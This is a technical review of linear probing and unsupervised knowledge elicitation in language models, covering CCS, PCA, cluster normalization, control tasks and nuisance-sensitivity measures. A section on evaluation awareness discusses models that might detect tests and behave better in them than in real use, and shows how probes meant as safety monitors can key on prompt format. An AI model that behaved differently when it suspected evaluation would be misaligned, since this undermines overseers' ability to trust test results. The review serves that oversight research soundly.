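The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. Assigning 0.5 to everything would also make it zero. The confidence loss discourages this because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

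Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this normalization, a probe could just detect the word "Yes", giving 1 to every $x^+$ and 0 to every $x^-$. Both losses would then be zero, but the probe would answer "Yes" to every question.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. The losses do not determine which side of the probe means "true", so in these tests the researchers chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

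### Any yes/no property satisfies the losses

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses themselves single out nothing. Let $h$ be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it contains the letter q. Define a probe by $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. The losses are then

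$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0,\qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The second term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers depend only on the letter q. A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. Under a version of the confidence loss that treats 0 and 1 alike, any probe can be converted into another that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any chosen way.

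The proofs don't show whether a linear probe can compute such a function, or whether training would find it. One obstacle is that the letter q is in both halves of a pair, so a direction that detects it gives both halves the same value, which the consistency loss penalizes. Satisfying the losses would require a direction that combines the property and the answer, with one sign for "q and Yes" or "no q and No" and the opposite sign for the other two cases.

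Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, point to evidence that models do represent such combinations. Suppose that each prompt contains a film review followed by the claim that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative", and then one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Let the activations have four coordinates:

| Coordinate | Value | "Positive" text minus "negative" text | The same after normalization |
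|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +10 for "positive", −10 for "negative" | 20 in every pair | 0 |
| Word | +5 for "Banana", −5 for "Shed" | 0 | 0 |
| Label and word combined | +3 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", otherwise −3 | +6 with "Banana", −6 with "Shed" | +6 or −6 |
| Truth | +1 if the label fits the review, otherwise −1 | +2 for a positive review, −2 for a negative one | +2 or −2 |

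Normalization removes the label, as intended, but it cannot remove the combined coordinate because that coordinate's mean over all "positive" texts is already zero. The combined coordinate now accounts for 90% of the variance in the differences, and truth accounts for 10%. Both are perfectly consistent, and they have the same form, since truth in this task also combines the label with a property of the review.

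Training then tends to settle on the larger of the two. Laurito and colleagues show why with a short identity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction after normalization, so that both have mean zero. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathbb{E}[X^2]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

The confidence loss rewards positions far from zero, which make the first two terms large. The consistency loss rewards putting the two halves on opposite sides of zero, which makes the last term add to the variance. A direction along which the differences vary widely therefore tends to do well on both losses, and PC1 of the differences is the direction with the highest variance. Burns and colleagues had tried PCA on the differences as a simpler alternative to CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it worked 97% to 98% as well.

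### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran the Banana and Shed experiment on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 50 random starts for each method. On ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and 2-means all classified the reviews well. With the inserted words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and 2-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the information needed to classify them, but the inserted words had a larger effect on the activations.

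Real datasets don't have such words at the end of their prompts, so the next experiment used a character's opinion instead. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly positive or negative. Again the unsupervised methods mostly predicted the inserted opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The researchers point out that the methods may have found only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than the model's representation of Alice's beliefs.

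In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and showed examples in which she named the topic of a text correctly unless it was about a company. It never stated her opinion on the text being tested. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, and those that gave wrong answers about companies were still accurate on other topics. PCA and 2-means mostly gave the right answer in this experiment.

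The results varied with the model and the dataset, as expected if the outcome depends on which factor is largest. When the task was to name a text's topic, the right answer stood out more in Chinchilla's activations than the inserted words "Banana" and "Shed", and PCA found it. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the inserted words than the other models were, and Alice's opinion had no clear effect on it until the prompt repeated the opinion five times.

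### Where truth sits among the components

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, attributed CCS's tendency to find high-variance directions to its confidence loss. This loss favours probabilities near 0 or 1, which a linear probe with weights of a given size can produce only along a direction where the activations vary a lot. On Llama-2-7B, they trained probes with only one of CCS's two losses on five datasets where CCS normally does well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with PC1, while those trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no component along the top directions.

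Schouten and Bloem also classified pairs by each of the first five principal components of their differences. On some datasets, the first component was no better than guessing, and a later one was nearly perfect.

| Dataset | Token | Accuracy of PC1 | Best of PC2 to PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Answer | 87% | 58% (PC2) |
| Locations of cities | Full stop | 51% | 97% (PC2) |
| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 53% | 92% (PC2) |
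| Comparisons | Full stop | 56% | 94% (PC4) |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | Answer | 54% | 71% (PC2) |

Choosing the component requires labels, so an unsupervised method could not have reached the result in the last column. But the result does show that the model represented the property clearly in a direction with less variance.

CCS had a median accuracy of 92% to 98% on the three full-stop datasets, much better than PC1. Farquhar and colleagues had concluded from the close agreement between CCS and PCA that the consistency loss has little effect. These results suggest that it helps when the largest direction in the differences is not consistent, but it can't help when a large direction is as consistent as truth, like the combined coordinate in the example.

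COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, seems to be such a case. The two answers to a question often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. After a host serves dinner, for instance, the guests might go hungry or be gracious. The most prominent contrasting direction separated bad outcomes from good ones, and the second one predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem had found these directions with a method of their own, which looks for directions $v$ where the ratio

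$$\frac{\sum_i\big(v\cdot(x_i^++x_i^-)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big[(v\cdot x_i^+)^2+(v\cdot x_i^-)^2\big]}$$

is small, or uses the difference between the two sums instead. The ratio is 0 if the two halves of each pair are exact opposites along $v$, and it does not depend on how much variance the direction has. Both versions matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and both scored no more than 53% on COPA. Dividing out the variance takes away one reason for choosing the wrong direction, but sentiment really does differ within these pairs.

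The method ranks all directions by how strongly they contrast, which can help identify datasets where CCS is unreliable. The top direction scored clearly above the rest on datasets where CCS worked reliably, while several directions had similar scores where CCS gave different results from different random starts.

### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalization, which tries to remove large distracting factors before the search for truth begins. It has five steps:

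1. Record the activation of the last token for both halves of each contrast pair.
2. Average the two halves. This cancels whatever has opposite values in them, including truth, and keeps what they share, such as the inserted word.
3. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Within each cluster, normalize the "positive" and "negative" activations separately, so that each group has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in every coordinate.
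5. Train CCS, or run PCA on the differences, with the normalized activations.

In the four-coordinate example, the averages differ only on the word coordinate, so the clusters are "Banana" and "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has +3 on the combined coordinate and every "negative" text has −3, so subtracting each group's mean sets that coordinate to zero. The truth coordinate remains, since half of the "positive" texts in the cluster are true and half are false, and it is the only one left to find.

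This depends on each cluster mixing positive and negative reviews. If the pairs clustered by the sentiment of the review, every "positive" text in one cluster would be true, and subtracting the mean would also remove the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the pair averages contain no information about the answer. That assumption seems doubtful for film reviews, since both texts in a pair contain the same review. It may have held well enough because the inserted words separated the pairs more than sentiment did.

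They tested the method on Mistral-7B, with normalization across the whole dataset as the baseline:

| Prompts | Method | Whole dataset | By cluster | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words added | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
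| True or false claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Clustering recovers much of the accuracy lost to a distracting word, but it barely helps PCA when the distraction is Alice's opinion. Accuracy stays below the labelled probe's in every case. Clustering also helped with five other models in the random-word experiment.

The distractions had less effect than in the earlier study. Few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice, even though their average accuracy on the reviews was low. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result with Alice's unstated opinion on any of three models, and CCS stayed accurate on all three with or without clustering. Evidently, an opinion misleads these methods much more easily on some models than on others.

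The last two rows of the table use the same claims with different instructions. The "Professor Smith" prompt describes a professor who researches every claim carefully and avoids common myths. It raises the accuracy of CCS by ten percentage points but does not change the accuracy of clustering. The labelled probe scores 81% with either prompt, so the information was available in both cases.

Laurito and colleagues see this as the limit of their method, which cannot distinguish the model's knowledge from a simulated character's. The experiment is indirect evidence, since the professor's prompt may have made truth a larger factor. Clustering would not solve the problem, because a character's beliefs would give opposite values to "Yes" and "No", just as truth does. They would cancel in the pair averages and so would not form clusters, and they would survive the normalization. Farquhar and colleagues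 expect the same difficulty for future methods with stricter consistency tests. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, and representing the beliefs of many people and groups is useful for predicting internet text.

### Politics, toxicity and rare threats

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions, using two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The methods included CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting the model for an answer, and combinations of many probes.

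In one test, the methods had to identify correct solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt added that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement is the most prominent of these features to the model. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by measuring prominence separately.

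Another test used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method mostly found it. When the prompt asked for accuracy, nearly all methods still matched the political leaning labels better. The exceptions were combinations of PCA probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in online comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The researchers also tried cluster normalization on some datasets and concluded that it did not meaningfully change the results.

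Another problem arises when nearly all the training examples have the same label. If every claim in the training set is true, then every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so normalization removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA got clearly worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. But they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect, even though the same argument applies.

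This matters for tasks such as spotting malicious computer commands, where almost all the examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a random harmless example ranks above a random malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from unlabelled commands alone scored above 0.75. The best result, 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, came from a probe trained with labels on a much simpler task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The same kind of probe scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. In the test with political statements, this kind of probe also followed political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy.

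## How trained classifiers learn the nuisance instead of the category

A probe is trained on labels, so it can ignore a large nuisance that would mislead PCA or contrast-consistent search. In the worked example from the first section, it gives language a weight of zero. But training only rewards a probe for separating the labelled classes, so any property that differs between those classes will help, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means.

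### What the training data leave open

In the worked example, language is +10 or −10 and the task category is +1 or −1. Suppose every arithmetic question in the training set is in English and every history question is in French. A common way to train a linear probe is to maximize the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Ignoring noise, the margin is widest along the line between the two classes, so the probe gives language ten times the weight of the category. The probe classifies new texts from the same collection perfectly. But a French arithmetic question gets a score of 10 × (−10) + 1 × 1 = −99, so the probe classifies all such questions as history.

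If 10% of the training texts break the pattern, the outcome depends on the training method. A probe that uses the difference between the class means still sorts by language, as the first section showed. Logistic regression, probably the most common kind of probe, is usually trained with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, added to the average loss, the probe gets the exceptions wrong when λ is above about 0.07 and right when it is lower. A weight of 0.1 on language moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on the category, so the probe can separate most of the texts with smaller weights by using language. When the penalty is strong, keeping the weights small reduces the total loss more than getting the exceptions right would.

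Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, studied the same effect in networks that could adapt to the penalty. In a simulation, they trained a small network and its linear readout together to recover two hidden variables. The network recovered both perfectly with or without a weight penalty. However, the variables accounted for 99% of the variance in its features with the penalty and 78% without it. A frozen language model can't increase the variance along a low-variance direction this way, so a penalty on the probe can only change which directions the probe uses.

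A linear probe could also recover the two variables almost perfectly from untrained networks with random weights and about 100 units, although the variables accounted for only about 20% of the variance in wide untrained networks. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence even that a network learned the property during training.

A probe trained without a penalty can still use a nuisance. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a widest-margin probe can do so even when the category's own coordinates would classify every training example correctly. If the nuisance agrees with the label on the examples closest to the boundary, giving it a little weight moves those examples away from the boundary and widens the margin. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the widest-margin solution if the classes are separable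 and training runs long enough.

In the worked example, the category coordinate puts one text from each class closest to the boundary. With 90% agreement between language and task, there is an 81% chance that both texts follow the pattern, in which case the probe gives language some weight. The theorem doesn't specify how much. In this example, with 2,000 training texts, translating a question would typically move the score by only 3% or 4% of the distance between the classes.

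Real activations have many coordinates (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B), so a linear probe trained on 2,000 texts can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Many directions then separate the training classes perfectly, and the labels don't identify which one carries the category.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much probes on an image network rely on such correlates. They trained a probe for each of 148 objects, such as dogs and cars, on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. For each object, they then collected images in which the probe wrongly detected it, and trained another probe to separate these from other images without the object. None of the new probe's training images contained the object, yet it classified new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original.

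The paper is probably right that much of a probe's accuracy comes from things that tend to accompany the object, but the 74% figure overstates how much. The false detections all had high scores on the original probe, so a probe trained to recognise them would recover part of the original direction even if that direction measured only the object and some noise.

### Control tasks

An early and widely used check on probes addresses a different problem. A powerful probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predicted parts of speech from ELMo, a language model older than most transformers. For comparison, they made a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same every time the word occurred. ELMo could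 not have learned these random labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

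The two probes are about equally accurate, but the MLP is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may exist only because words are easier to identify there.

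*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task's design. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible probe for the control task is therefore a list of words and their labels, so the control task is a poor match for the real one.

A larger limitation of selectivity here is that it only guards against memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. Suppose again that all the arithmetic questions are in English and all the history questions are in French. A probe that uses only the language of the text has perfect accuracy on the task labels. If each text had a random label instead, a probe could do no better than chance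 on new texts. The selectivity would be 50 points, the highest possible with two classes, although the probe does not use the category.

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a nuisance by designing control tasks around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the labels and the individual states.

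The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC gap of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't explain all of their success. The same check would work for language or length, as long as the researcher knows which nuisance to suspect.

### Evaluation prompts and benchmark layout

A crossed design is a more direct test because it includes cases in which the category and the nuisance predict different answers. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used one to examine evidence for evaluation awareness, the ability of language models to detect that they are being tested. This ability matters for safety because a model that detects a test might behave better in it than in real use.

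Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between testing and deployment. They built their chosen probe from 203 questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, each paired with the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two answers. It separated prompts typical of tests from prompts typical of real use with an AUROC of 0.816, and it classified 100% of the prompts in one safety test about insider trading as test-like.

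To rule out superficial explanations, Nguyen and colleagues classified the prompts by length alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.584, and by the number of special characters, which gave 0.598. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature rather than spurious correlations. But these baselines exclude only two features, one at a time, and layout involves many more, such as lettered options and the fixed wording of a question. The researchers noticed that the prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe misclassified some users' maths problems as tests. They also trained probes only on the difference between "Yes" and "No", without the questions about evaluation, and these reached 0.682, giving them more than half of the main probe's advantage over chance.

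Devbunova used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test a different kind of probe, trained directly on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and maths. The user requests were the opening messages of real chats collected in ShareGPT. They were much shorter, with a median of 113 characters against 248, so Devbunova sampled them to match the benchmark questions' distribution of lengths, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

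In these two groups, all evaluation prompts are in benchmark format and all deployment prompts are casual. Devbunova added two groups that reverse this pairing. The casual evaluation prompts are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. For the deployment prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. Devbunova trained a standard probe on the original two groups and a paired probe on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

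| Prompts | Intended context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

When format and category conflict, the standard probe almost always classifies by format, much like the probe in the example where language and task always matched. Length can't be the main reason, since the two training groups had matched lengths. Formal language can't be the main reason either, because the probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark template.

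An early version of the rewritten prompts gave lower figures, between 55% and 70%, because DeepSeek-V3 had filled in some of the answers. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to about 94%. Apparently, the probe is less likely to classify a question as a benchmark question when its answer is filled in.

The 94.5% may not all be errors. Many people would also call a user's request a test question once it is rewritten as a question with four options and no answer. Devbunova labels it deployment because of where it came from. But the label doesn't affect the main finding that changing the layout alone reverses the standard probe's classification.

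The result for the paired probe is harder to interpret. The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% is partly because the paired probe trained on 80% of the rewritten prompts, while the standard probe had seen none. More importantly, the design crosses context with format but not with source. All the deployment prompts began as ShareGPT requests, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. A probe could therefore classify every group correctly by recognising MuTual dialogues and distinguishing original benchmark questions from DeepSeek-V3's imitations.

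The 100% figure for MuTual makes this explanation quite plausible. The opening line of a dialogue contains little evidence of a test, so a probe that detects every such line has probably learned what MuTual looks like. These lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and Devbunova did not match the prompts for length.

A fairer test would use evaluation prompts from datasets that the paired probe had not seen. Devbunova in effect ran such a test by applying both probes to 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. Because these prompts are meant for testing models, the result also suggests that the paired probe did not learn a general concept of evaluation.

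Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same dataset three months later. They first asked models directly whether prompts came from an evaluation. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on the crossed dataset, where it tended to label anything in benchmark format an evaluation. The models' answers therefore had much the same weakness as the standard probe.

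They also used Nguyen and colleagues' method to train probes on ten Gemma models, then applied the probes to the crossed dataset. This comes closer to testing the 2025 claim than Devbunova's experiment does, because the training prompts did not contrast benchmarks with chats. AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, so some signal may remain when the format changes. But each figure is the highest from 25 to 47 layers, and the best layer was apparently chosen on the same data. The averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60.

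Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have a representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. Their main evidence comes from rewriting the prompts in a different dataset. After the rewrites, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy when asked directly fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the rewrites only paraphrased the prompts or added the same instructions to all of them, so the probe could still use any other difference between the test prompts and the user prompts.

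### Reasoning type and dataset source

In Devbunova's original two groups, format and context were confounded but could be separated by adding new prompts. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a case where the label and the source were the same variable. They collected 750 problems, 250 for each of three types of reasoning:

- Deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0, which asks for conclusions that follow from a passage and offers four options.
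- Inductive problems came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, also with four options.
- Abductive problems came from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.

A linear probe on the last input token of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40, and the three types formed well-separated clusters. Sahoo and colleagues say that researchers usually take results like these as evidence that a model represents each type of reasoning differently.

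They then used regression to remove the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response from the activations. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

Regressing out the source was certain to reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, whether or not the model represented reasoning types. Every deductive problem came from LogiQA and every LogiQA problem was deductive, and the other two types each matched a single source in the same way. Regressing out the source therefore gives all three types the same mean, which leaves an ordinary linear probe with nothing to separate them by. In the worked example, treating arithmetic and history questions as two sources would likewise leave only noise in the category coordinate, even though the original activations encoded the category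 almost perfectly.

Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations, where they note that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. They did not run that version. It would be more informative but not decisive, because problems of different types can also differ in subject and vocabulary.

They also report that the number of options alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, and say that this shows how easily a probe could exploit it. That figure is no better than chance, so it can't show this. It is also too low. A classifier that knows only the number of options can label every two-option problem abductive and be right each time. If it labels every four-option problem deductive, it will be right about half of them. With equal classes, its accuracy is

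$$\tfrac13\times 1+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac23$$

or 66.7%. The reported figure equals the contribution of the αNLI problems alone, so the classifier may not have fitted properly.

Even the corrected baseline does not explain the probe's success. With only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe still separated the datasets almost perfectly. The study's title is therefore wrong if "format" means the number of options, and only a possible explanation if it means everything that distinguishes the datasets, including their topics and vocabulary.

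The two experiments that did not involve probes are also inconclusive. In one, the researchers compared the model's written solutions with short descriptions of each type of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. With about 750 solutions, this is around five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%, although the researchers call it near chance. The result is still hard to interpret because the comparison used the cosine similarity of last-layer activations, which can depend on a few coordinates that have little to do with meaning.

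In the other experiment, the researchers added the difference between two types' mean activations to the model's activations while the model attempted problems it had previously got wrong. It solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when the researchers added random directions of the same size. The gap between these solve rates was not significant (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 problems and 20 random directions. With 20 directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the added direction would have had to outperform every random one to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

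The study does show that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence for separate representations of reasoning types. Each type of reasoning in the collection comes from its own source, so a probe trained to predict the source is the same probe, with the same 100% accuracy. No analysis of these activations could show whether the probe had learned the source or the type of reasoning. Separating them would require a dataset that contains all three types of reasoning, or the same problems rewritten in several formats. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that researchers build benchmarks of this kind.

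### Measuring how much a probe uses a nuisance

As the first section showed, a probe's score can mix the category $T$ with the nuisance $N$ (each 0 or 1). Klein used four measures to find out how much of each goes into it:

- Decodability (DEC) is the AUROC of the score for $T$, on texts where $T$ and $N$ agree as often as in training. This is the usual measure of success.
- Leakage (LEAK) is how well the score predicts $N$ among texts with the same $T$. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5, averaged over the two values of $T$, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.
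- CONFLICT is the AUROC for $T$ on only those texts where $T$ and $N$ disagree.
- Nuisance sensitivity ($\mathrm{CF}_N$) is the average change in the score when an edit to the text changes only $N$, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two classes of $T$. The gap comes from texts in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated. A positive value means that the edit moves the score in the direction that the training correlation would suggest.

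Applying these measures to three probes in the worked example, with 90% agreement between language and task, shows how they differ:

| Probe | DEC | LEAK | CONFLICT | $\mathrm{CF}_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category coordinate only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Category plus 0.05 times language | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Difference between class means | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 80 |

The last probe sorts almost entirely by language, yet its AUROC is 0.99. It ranks a pair of texts wrongly only if both are exceptions, which happens in 1% of pairs. CONFLICT and $\mathrm{CF}_N$ distinguish it from the middle probe, but LEAK does not, because both probes' scores predict language perfectly once the task is fixed. Klein warns that a high CONFLICT score does not prove a probe is good, since a score equal to −$N$ would also get 1.00.

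Klein tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it in four settings. For restaurant reviews, the category was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. For online biographies, the category was surgeon or nurse and the nuisance was gender. The other two settings used Amazon reviews, and the category in both was whether the review was negative. The nuisance was whether the review contained a negation such as "not" in one setting, and whether it used the first person in the other.

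In each setting, Klein trained 70 kinds of linear probe on 2,000 texts, varying the layer, the training method and the strength of any penalty. People had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the other edits. In the biographies, the model changed only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Klein kept an edit only if two language models both accepted it.

The table gives results for training data with 90% agreement. The ranges cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

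| Category and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Qwen | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative opinion and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

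For some Qwen probes, rewriting only what a review says about the food moves the "service" score 83% of the way to the opposite class. Some Qwen biography probes are more than four times as sensitive to gender as others that are just as accurate.

Accuracy is little help in choosing between these probes. Among the more accurate ones, the rank correlation between AUROC and $\mathrm{CF}_N$ ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model. Checking that a probe responds to the category doesn't help much either. When Klein used edits that changed only the opinion of the service, all the most accurate restaurant probes responded strongly, whether or not they were also sensitive to food.

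### Training correlation as the main cause

The two Amazon settings suggest that a nuisance's natural link with the category does not explain how sensitive probes are to it. In natural reviews, 64% of negative ones contain a negation, compared with 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance agreed with the category 90% of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

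When the nuisance and category were unrelated in the training data, the average effect mostly disappeared, and $\mathrm{CF}_N$ for the most accurate probes was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings. For the Qwen biography probes, $\mathrm{CF}_N$ was between 0.01 and 0.14 at 70% agreement, compared with 0.09 to 0.42 at 90%. The sensitivity therefore comes mainly from the correlation in the probe's training set and grows with it.

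Agreement of 90% is close to the natural figures for the biographies. In the restaurant reviews, natural agreement is only 80% in one class and 73% in the other, so the 83% shift is probably larger than a probe trained on ordinary reviews would show. Even at 70% agreement, the most accurate Qwen probes had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54.

Restaurant reviews also show that balanced training data may not be enough. Even when food and service were unrelated in training, the most accurate Qwen probes had sensitivities between 0.02 and 0.28. Changes in opposite directions partly offset each other in the average. The median absolute change was 0.25, compared with only 0.06 when neutral words were replaced with synonyms, though those edits were smaller.

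This is partly because the directions for food and service overlap in the activations, with a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.83. A probe based on the difference between class means points along the service direction, so a change of opinion about the food also moves its score, even if the two opinions were unrelated in training. The overlap predicted the food sensitivity of such probes with an average error of 0.11. Making the probe's direction perpendicular to the food direction can avoid the problem, provided enough of the service direction remains.

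Two other language models judged that 12% to 22% of Klein's accepted negation edits had changed the meaning or damaged the text. CONFLICT avoids this problem because it needs no edits. In an additional setting, the category was whether an online comment was toxic, and the nuisance was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. With 90% agreement in training, all of the most accurate probes had a CONFLICT score below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Yet their AUROC on texts like the training data was above 0.92.

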